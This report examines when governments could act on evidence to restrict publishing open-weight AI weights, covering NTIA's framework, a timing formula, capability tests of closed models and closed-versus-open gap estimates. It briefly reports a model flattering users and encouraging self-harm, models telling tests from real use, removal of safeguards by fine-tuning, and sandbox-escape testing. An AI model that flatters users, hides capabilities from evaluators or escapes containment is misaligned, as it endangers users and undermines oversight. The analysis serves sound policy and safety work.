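# Leading and lagging indicators for restricting open-weight AI models

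## Why the timing of evidence matters once weights can be published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets people use the model only through its own services or those of its partners. Since 2023 the US government has considered whether it should ever stop a developer from publishing the parameters of a very capable model, and what evidence would justify that. Nobody can recall parameters after publication, so a restriction has to take effect beforehand, and the evidence for it has to arrive earlier still.

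The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, described this problem in terms of leading and lagging indicators in its 2024 advice to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A leading indicator is a signal that appears before any open-weight model has the capability in question, while a lagging indicator appears only after weights with that capability are public. For example, if testers find that a closed model can break into a corporate network unaided, and no open-weight model can yet do so, their result is a leading indicator. A criminal case in which the attacker used a downloaded model is a lagging indicator.

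### What publication allows, and why nobody can undo it

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by calculating with billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, the developer adjusts these weights over an enormous set of examples until the outputs are good enough to use. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

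Developers can share a model to different degrees. Some keep it entirely to themselves. Others offer a chatbot, or an interface through which customers' software sends requests, and a few let customers fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data) without giving them the weights. Developers can also release the weights for download, with or without the training code and data. Most downloadable models come without the full code and data, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source". Meta, for instance, published its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code. For a government considering restrictions, the release of the weights is the step that matters most, because until then the developer can still withdraw access.

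Downloadable models have several benefits. Fine-tuning a finished model takes far less money, skill and computing power than training one, so a small company can adapt a model to legal drafting, or a university can adapt one to a language that large firms neglect. A hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' data there. Safety researchers can also study a downloaded model's internals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, outside researchers could do this with a model close to the best then available.

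The same access lets users remove most of the controls that closed developers rely on. Closed developers often use separate filters to screen a model's inputs and outputs, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave the filters out. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and users can fine-tune a downloaded copy to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models modified specifically to disable safeguards, and they argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. They think protective techniques can at most make this onerous. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with prompts called "jailbreaks", but the provider can patch the weakness for everyone at once, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

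Publishers also cannot see what people do with copies of the model running on private machines. A developer that keeps its weights closed can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and shut accounts.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to illustrate that releasing open weights is permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model's weights were open and users were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model over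 BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could take it down.

A more drastic withdrawal followed on June 12, 2026, when a US export-control order required the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It objected that the government had seen only a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor software flaws. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, and the Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic then began restoring access worldwide. Whether or not the order was a mistake, the government could reverse it within weeks. It could also reverse a ban on publishing weights, though people would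 lose the benefits of the weights in the meantime, but it could not reverse their publication.

### Risk compared with what already exists

An open-weight model's potential for harm is not by itself a reason to stop its publication, because people might do the same harm with a closed model, a search engine or an older downloaded model. Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond what those tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a framework for assessing marginal risk and finds that existing research was too thin to determine its size in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

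NTIA adopted the idea a few months later and set three conditions. A risk counts as marginal if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, if it is greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and if future open-weight models would add it to the risk from those already public. The last condition ties marginal risk to timing. The first open-weight model with a dangerous capability adds most of the risk. An equally capable model published a month later adds much less, so a restriction that applies only to the later model achieves little.

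If officials compare each new model only with its predecessor, every release can look acceptable while the total risk climbs, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another. A government could avoid this problem by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, but it would then sometimes restrict a model even though anyone can already get similar ones.

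### The NTIA recommendations of 2024

NTIA was answering a request in President Biden's October 2023 executive order about "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could perform tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. NTIA gathered 332 public comments and weighed three options: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring while keeping the option to restrict, and leaving openness alone or actively promoting it.

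In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended monitoring open-weight models instead of restricting them. It concluded that the evidence at the time did not show either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It also worried that a ban would stop research that might produce better evidence.

NTIA's explanation for the poor evidence still holds. Most researchers study models that are already out, so their results describe the present baseline and only weakly support claims about the next release. NTIA warned that unless research and monitoring changed, the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after the model was public.

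NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a procedure in three steps:

1. Collect evidence. The government would encourage, and where it had the authority require, audits of certain models, closed ones included. It would keep a list of specific risks, each with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. A threshold here is the value at which the government has said it will consider acting.
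2. Evaluate the evidence, by comparing the indicators with their thresholds and by tracking how far open-weight models trail closed ones.
3. Act, if the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The responses run from licensing or banning publication to measures that leave the weights alone, such as controls on the physical materials that a weapon would need.

NTIA reasoned that the capabilities of the best closed models are a good guide to what open-weight models will be able to do "within months or years", so a test of a closed model can serve as a leading indicator for open ones. The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. NTIA called this the "policymaking runway". It argued that once any open-weight model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation altogether,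 so restrictions work best before that point.

The argument depends on closed models acquiring dangerous skills before open-weight models do. If an open-weight model acquired one first, tests of closed models would give no warning of it. At least in cyberattack, this has not happened. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, has tracked cyberattack skills since 2023 and has consistently found that the most capable models are closed.

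US practice has since followed the scheme only in part. The Trump administration set up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models before release, but open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The government can still test closed models, which is where NTIA expected early warning to come from. But the exemption removes a check at the last moment when a US publisher could still withhold its weights.

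### The timing test

NTIA observed that the length of the runway affects how quickly policymakers have to respond. A little arithmetic makes the relation exact. Start the clock when a closed model reaches some dangerous capability, and let

- *g* be the capability gap, so that an open-weight model with the same capability comes out at time *g*;
- *d* be the delay before anyone has a usable signal about the closed model;
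- *r* be the response time, which a government needs to go from a usable signal to a restriction in force.

The lead time, from the usable signal to the release of the open weights, is *g* − *d*. The restriction takes effect at time *d* + *r*, and it has to do so before time *g*. The signal is therefore useful for stopping that release only if

*g* − *d* > *r*.

In a hypothetical case, an open-weight model matches the closed one after 12 months, testers need 3 months to produce a result that officials will act on, and the government needs another 6 months to bring in a restriction. That leaves a lead time of 9 months after the test result, so the restriction arrives 3 months before the weights are public. If the gap shrinks to 8 months and the testers and government work just as fast, the lead time falls to 5 months and the restriction comes into force a month after the weights are public.

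Each of the three quantities is harder to measure than the formula suggests. The delay *d* covers more than running a test. Testers need access to the model and enough elicitation, which is the work with tools, prompts and further training that brings out a model's full ability. If they do too little, they will miss the capability at first and *d* will grow. Officials also have to find the result convincing, and NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access. Every extra month spent on firmer evidence shortens the lead time by a month. Bengio and colleagues describe this general problem as the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. However, evaluators often measure the gap from one public release to the next, so a developer or government body that tests a closed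 model before its release can have a result before the gap begins. In that case *d* is negative and the lead time is longer than the gap.

The response time depends heavily on the powers a government already has. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible bases for restricting weights, and new legislation would presumably take far longer. The order of June 2026 shows how short *r* can be when the power exists and only one company can shut off access. It is weak evidence of how fast a government could bind every developer that might publish weights. NTIA judged in 2024 that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond effectively to many of these risks.

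Nobody knows the gap *g* when deciding on a restriction. Officials have to estimate it from earlier pairs of models, and their estimates change. Commenters in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* put it at anything from six months to a year and a half, and some declined to guess. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyberattack skills. A cautious government would plan for the short end of the range, since the gap ends when any developer publishes an open-weight model with the capability. That developer may well be beyond the government's reach. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, and NTIA thought that restrictions would depend largely on agreement between countries. A restriction has to pass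 the timing test to work, but passing is far from sufficient. Theft could also eliminate the gap without warning, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025.

### Other uses of the gap, and whom a delay slows down

A signal that comes too late for a restriction may still leave time to prepare defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. She doubts that governments can stop the spread of capable models for long, and would use the time to build resilience. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly treats open-weight models' lag behind the frontier as preparation time for cyber defenders. The same calculation applies,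 with the time needed to prepare in place of *r*.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that holding back weights delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign release, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software may have none of these options. Commey gives each group a constant yearly rate λ of finding a substitute, so the chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). With the paper's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. After one year, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking the capability and a defender a 50% chance. Immediate publication would therefore help defenders more, if both groups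 could make equal use of the model.

These rates are assumptions, and different ones could reverse the comparison. Commey does not conclude that publication is the better policy. Opportunistic attackers, who have few ways to find a substitute, gain almost the full capability when weights are published, and some losses are permanent. Commey also considers giving selected defenders access before publication. This gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are public. A government that passes the timing test still has to ask whom its restriction would delay.

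### Signals that miss one release

Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the level of dangerous capability in question. In the earlier invented case, the open-weight model came out in month 8. If police trace a series of break-ins to it in month 10, the lead time for that level of capability is minus 2 months. But open-weight models might not reach a more dangerous level, such as the ability to attack well-defended networks, until month 20. For that level, the same police evidence would come 10 months early, which is longer than the 6 months the government needs.

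A late signal can help with the next release. It can show that criminals use a skill that testers had previously seen only in the laboratory. The release that nobody anticipated also gives a new measurement of *g*. The powers and staff that a government puts in place too late for one model are ready for its successor, which shortens *r*.

How much this helps depends on how different the next level is from the last. NTIA accepted that research on released models can inform decisions about future models to the extent that it helps in judging what those models will be able to do. Break-ins at poorly defended firms may be weak evidence about well-defended ones. Past gaps between closed and open-weight models are also an uncertain guide. UK AISI warned that the four-to-seven-month gap it found does not predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed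 models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the more dangerous level had reached open weights by month 14 instead of month 20, the police evidence would have come too late for that release as well.

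## Capability tests on closed frontier models

Developers and government institutes test the most capable closed models for dangerous skills, usually before release, and publish some of the results. These results are a leading indicator for open-weight models.

Developers publish most results in a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and safeguards. Several developers also have written policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that name the capability levels at which they will add protections. When a developer announces that a model has reached or may have reached one of these levels, governments everywhere get a dated signal without access to the model.

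### How the tests work

Testers cannot have a model help someone build a biological weapon, so they test parts of the work and use harmless tasks that resemble it. The simplest tests are sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Its questions combine text and images, and testers can compare a model's results with those of human experts. In longer tests, the model plans a process of many steps using search tools and biology software. Biosecurity specialists also question the model for days at a time, which developers call red teaming.

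Cyber tests are easier to score because the tester can check whether the model succeeded. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, it has to chain many such steps together to take over a simulated network. A good score on virology questions, by contrast, does not show what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

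Developers run many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Those scores are the most relevant to a government concerned with open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model is below a dangerous level, because a model that fails an easy task will presumably fail the real one. A rule-in test can show that a model has reached that level. Rule-in tests are harder to build and typically involve human volunteers, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A model that scores too high on a rule-out test may still be below the dangerous level, but the test can't show that it is.

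### Precautionary findings in biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that includes filters on biological-weapons content and tighter security around the weights. Anthropic designed the level for models that could significantly help people with basic science training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy calls for the stronger protections both when a model reaches a threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

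The test results pointed in different directions:

| Biology test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, given five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as an earlier Claude model already was |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
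| Four sets of laboratory-research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | One complete, workable design | None |

Anthropic also relied on a small human trial and on specialist reviews. In the trial, Opus 4 helped participants almost as much as the level the company considered dangerous. The specialists found substantially more risk in some parts of the work but critical errors in others. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, both in the uncertain range. Anthropic still judged it below the threshold and released it with the ordinary protections. Anthropic therefore decided on each model by weighing all the evidence together, and another developer with the same scores might have decided differently.

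OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. At correcting faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it beat four in five PhD experts but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. SecureBio found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that reward gathering many sources. On ten such questions, which SecureBio chose because o3 usually failed them, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged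 1.5.

OpenAI justified its caution by arguing that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if no single improvement looked important. It later treated gpt-5-thinking, a GPT-5 model, the same way and in nearly the same words. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

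A company that adds a filter in response to such a finding can easily remove it later. A ban on publishing weights is more restrictive and calls for stronger evidence. But publication is permanent, so there is a case for acting on weaker evidence than a reversible decision would require. Findings of this kind also become less informative as models improve. Each new model does better on rule-out tests, whether or not it would help a real attacker, so eventually nobody will be able to rule out danger from any leading model.

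Waiting for a clearer answer may not work either. In April 2026, eleven months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still found it hard to be confident whether its much stronger Claude Mythos Preview passed a very similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If the lag in biology is roughly similar, open-weight models reached Opus 4's level while the question about closed models was still unsettled.

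Anthropic's biology thresholds also do not measure marginal risk, because the company compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2023 tools. A model released in 2026 could easily exceed that baseline by a wide margin yet add little to what is already public.

### The cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to a limited group of partners for cyber defence. Anthropic said in the system card that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, were most concerned that it could combine several partial exploits into a complete attack.

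Anthropic's evidence on cyber capabilities was much more direct than its evidence on biology. In one test, it gave its models a set of crashes in the Firefox 147 browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, and asked them to turn one into full control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, could exploit only one of the underlying bugs, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview exploited four. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time and Opus 4.6 67%.

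The British government's testers independently reached a similar conclusion. The main test in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second test that simulates industrial equipment. A newer version of the model soon finished the corporate test in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to AISI results from May 2026 quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

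These networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. In other tests before release, the model found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. For the timing test, Mythos Preview's results are therefore a strong leading indicator of attacks on poorly defended organisations but a weak one of attacks on well-defended ones.

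Anthropic noted in the system card that its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A government that responded only to formal threshold crossings would not have acted, even though the evidence of dangerous capability was better than for Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. Officials need to read the test results as well as the developer's conclusions about them.

A reassuring result can also go out of date quickly. In July 2025, less than nine months before Mythos Preview came out, OpenAI found ChatGPT agent to be below its High level in cybersecurity. One reason was that the model could not complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer, even with a rough plan to follow.

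### Trends as an earlier warning

A government could try to get more notice by extrapolating from past test results to skills that no closed model has yet. UK AISI publishes the most useful data for this. In December 2025, it reported that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. During 2025, it also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

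UK AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the newest models have since exceeded that rate too.

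Such revisions can greatly change a forecast. If a dangerous skill requires tasks 16 times as long as the best model can now complete (four doublings), it is 32 months away at eight months per doubling, but only about 19 months away at 4.7. A change in the estimate over three months would have cut the expected warning time by more than a year. Trend data can justify preparing a legal power early, but they are too unstable to determine when to use it.

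Comparing models with experts is already much less useful in biology. Models first beat biology PhD holders on UK AISI's private question set in 2024 and have since far outscored them. Officials could not use further gains on the same questions to judge how close a model is to helping someone make a weapon.

### Do closed models predict open ones?

Open-weight models have later acquired the cyberattack skills that closed models showed first. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released some months earlier. But open-weight models differ from closed ones in their training data, the tools around them and the computing power that users can afford. Any of these differences could make a prediction based on closed-model tests wrong for a particular skill.

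In the most direct check, OpenAI tried to make its own open-weight model as dangerous as possible before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser. The resulting model scored one point higher than the closed o3 on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same on average.

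In this case, the closed model's score was a good guide to the most that a determined attacker could get from the open-weight one. But this is only one pair of models, and both came from the same company and shared many of its training methods. A model from another developer could have quite different strengths.

Filtering hazardous data out of gpt-oss's training seems to have made little difference to its biology capability. OpenAI removed harmful biological material and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with the closed o4-mini, whose training data had not been cut in the same way. After both models were trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest. Removing far more material might have a larger effect, so a closed model's score could overstate the risk from an open-weight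 model trained that way.

Tools are a larger complication. ChatGPT agent's advantage over o3 lay mostly in finding and combining sources, and much of that ability comes from software around the model. Someone who downloads a weaker open-weight model can add a browser and train the model to search better, so it can become more dangerous after release without new weights from its developer. A comparison that gives tools only to the closed model would make the open one look further behind than it is.

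The effect of extra computing power depends on the task. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of their model answer biology questions independently and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores. In cyberattack tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An open-weight model might also improve with enough computing power, but only attackers who can pay for long runs would benefit. To predict what ordinary criminals could do, testers need scores at a budget they can afford.

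Tests of closed chatbots also give no warning about specialised tools. NTIA pointed to biological design models such as Evo, which works with DNA, RNA and proteins, and noted that some such tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A university group could train and publish one before any leading closed model has shown the same skill. A closed model's score is a reasonable forecast for general-purpose open models if testers compare one skill at a time, with refusals removed and similar tools and budgets, but governments need a separate indicator for specialised biology models.

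### What outsiders cannot see

Developers choose what to test and what to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human trial of AI help with biological weapons for only one, Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that publishes nothing found nothing, kept its results private or never ran the test. Anthropic withholds some biology thresholds and scores because they are sensitive, but shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. The National Nuclear Security Administration runs the nuclear-risk tests and gives Anthropic only high-level results, so the US government knows more about these risks than the company does.

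Tests also stop being useful when models score near the top or pass the human comparison. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag problems, in each of ten attempts. Anthropic omitted from the system card the biology tests that an earlier model had saturated, and wrote that its conclusions depended increasingly on subjective judgement. It makes sense for a developer to drop old tests that reveal nothing more about its newest model. But a government could still use them to see when open-weight models reach the level closed models had reached a year before, provided someone keeps running them.

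Models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. This makes a low score on a closed model weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and a government that relied on it would start preparing too late.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change may also make its reports less useful for decisions about open weights. The company now focuses less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk with safeguards in place. If it thinks the safeguards are strong enough, it may go into less detail about the threshold. That is reasonable for a model that only the company can run. But open weights would have no filters around them, so a government needs to know whether the model has crossed the threshold, which the developer now has less reason to investigate.

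### Would earlier access help?

Companies can use closed models internally for some time before the public hears of them. Anthropic gave its staff the first version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. If a government had received a usable test result that day, and an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview four months after the announcement, the government would have had about five and a half months of lead time instead of four. That would have been enough time to bring in a restriction that takes five months, but not one that takes six.

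Six weeks probably overstates the gain. Testing takes time even with full access, and Anthropic notes that it takes longer as models approach a threshold. Early versions may also be weaker than later ones, as the improvement between the April and May results suggests. Anthropic had already given the model to outside testers, including government organisations, so some officials may have used part of the six weeks. A government would also find it hard to justify a public ban using confidential results.

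A government would gain more from access to internal test results when a developer uses a model internally for longer. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Another company might keep a similar model for its own use and publish nothing. A government without access to that company's internal results might then learn of the capability only when an open-weight model already had it.

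## Measurements of the gap between closed and open models

How much warning a test of closed models gives about open ones depends on the capability gap between them. The main estimates of this gap for 2026, from UK AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the research group Epoch AI, range from about four months to about eight. They differ partly because the gap varies by skill and partly because evaluators convert scores into months in different ways.

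### From test scores to months

An evaluator first has to put all the models on one scale, because models released a year apart have often taken different tests. CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

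*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values of capability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit which models solved which tasks, then scales them so that every 400 extra points of capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its May 2026 evaluation, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 1260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

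*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a simple rule for converting a difference in scores into a difference in dates. If an open-weight model with score *S* comes out on date *D*, and a closed model first scored at least *S* on date *T*, the gap is *D* − *T*.

Epoch AI publishes enough data to work an example. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI scored alongside these closed models:

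| Model | Weights | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | November 13, 2025 | 149.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April 20, 2026 | 151.60 |

Gemini 3 Pro is the first closed model in the table to score at least 151.60. It came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, which makes the gap five months.

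A small change in the measurement rule gives a very different gap. The frontier advances in jumps, and an open-weight model usually falls between two successive leading closed models. Kimi K2.6, for example, falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If an evaluator counts from the leading closed model it has overtaken, GPT-5, the gap is 256 days, or more than eight months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28 and its interval for Gemini 3 Pro from 150.79 to 161.36, so the true order of the two could easily be reversed. To allow for this, Epoch AI repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random and recalculates the index each time. It counts an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous standard makes the gap look shorter than a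 comparison of best estimates would.

Epoch AI also averages the gap over days rather than releases. After a new open-weight model comes out, the gap grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. If no better open-weight model had appeared by May 20, Kimi K2.6's five-month gap would have grown to six months. Estimates that compare only release dates, as UK AISI's do, measure the gap when it is shortest.

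### The estimates

Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI had found an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 using the same rule for when an open-weight model has caught up, so by this measure the gap has grown slightly. That rule is generous. If an open-weight model had to have a higher best estimate than the closed model to count as caught up, the 2026 average would be six months.

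Epoch AI also gives the gap in index points, with an average of 8 and a 90% interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Someone who hears "four months behind" may therefore think open-weight models are closer to the frontier than they are.

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It weighted results from five fields equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and drew a trend line through the leading models, which smooths out the jumps between model releases. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones, but the two comparisons give nearly the same result as long as the best Chinese models have open weights.

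In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. CAISI found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older.

UK AISI measured only cyber skills, and its public estimate does not combine the results into a single scale. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and looked for closed models with similar success rates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The published range of four to seven months comes from these two kinds of test and is not a statistical margin of error. UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight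 models released from January to September 2025 had found gaps of six to ten months.

The most recent estimate of the gap in cyber capabilities is for GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, in a summary dated October 16, that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

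| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Skills | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber, long attacks | Just under 7 |
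| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The figure of about 18 months, which some commenters gave NTIA in 2024, is now only of historical interest.

Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match, so the cyber rows don't show that the gap narrowed until July and then widened again. The fall in UK AISI's estimates from 6–10 months to 4–7 is better evidence of a trend, because the institute measured both periods and chose the 70 tasks to allow comparison with its older results.

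### Why one model gets several gaps

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. CAISI used a set of tests that it had committed to in advance, and found the model closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On published science and mathematics questions V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6, and sometimes better:

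| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 60% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% |

One likely reason is that developers tune their models to well-known public tests. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and suggests that their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Its own index relies on public results, so its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low. But the table does not clearly show tuning, because V4 Pro also did poorly on capture-the-flag challenges from a public platform, and the mathematics scores are too close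 to 100% to show much difference. Some of the six-month disagreement probably reflects skills that V4 Pro lacks and DeepSeek's chosen tests do not measure.

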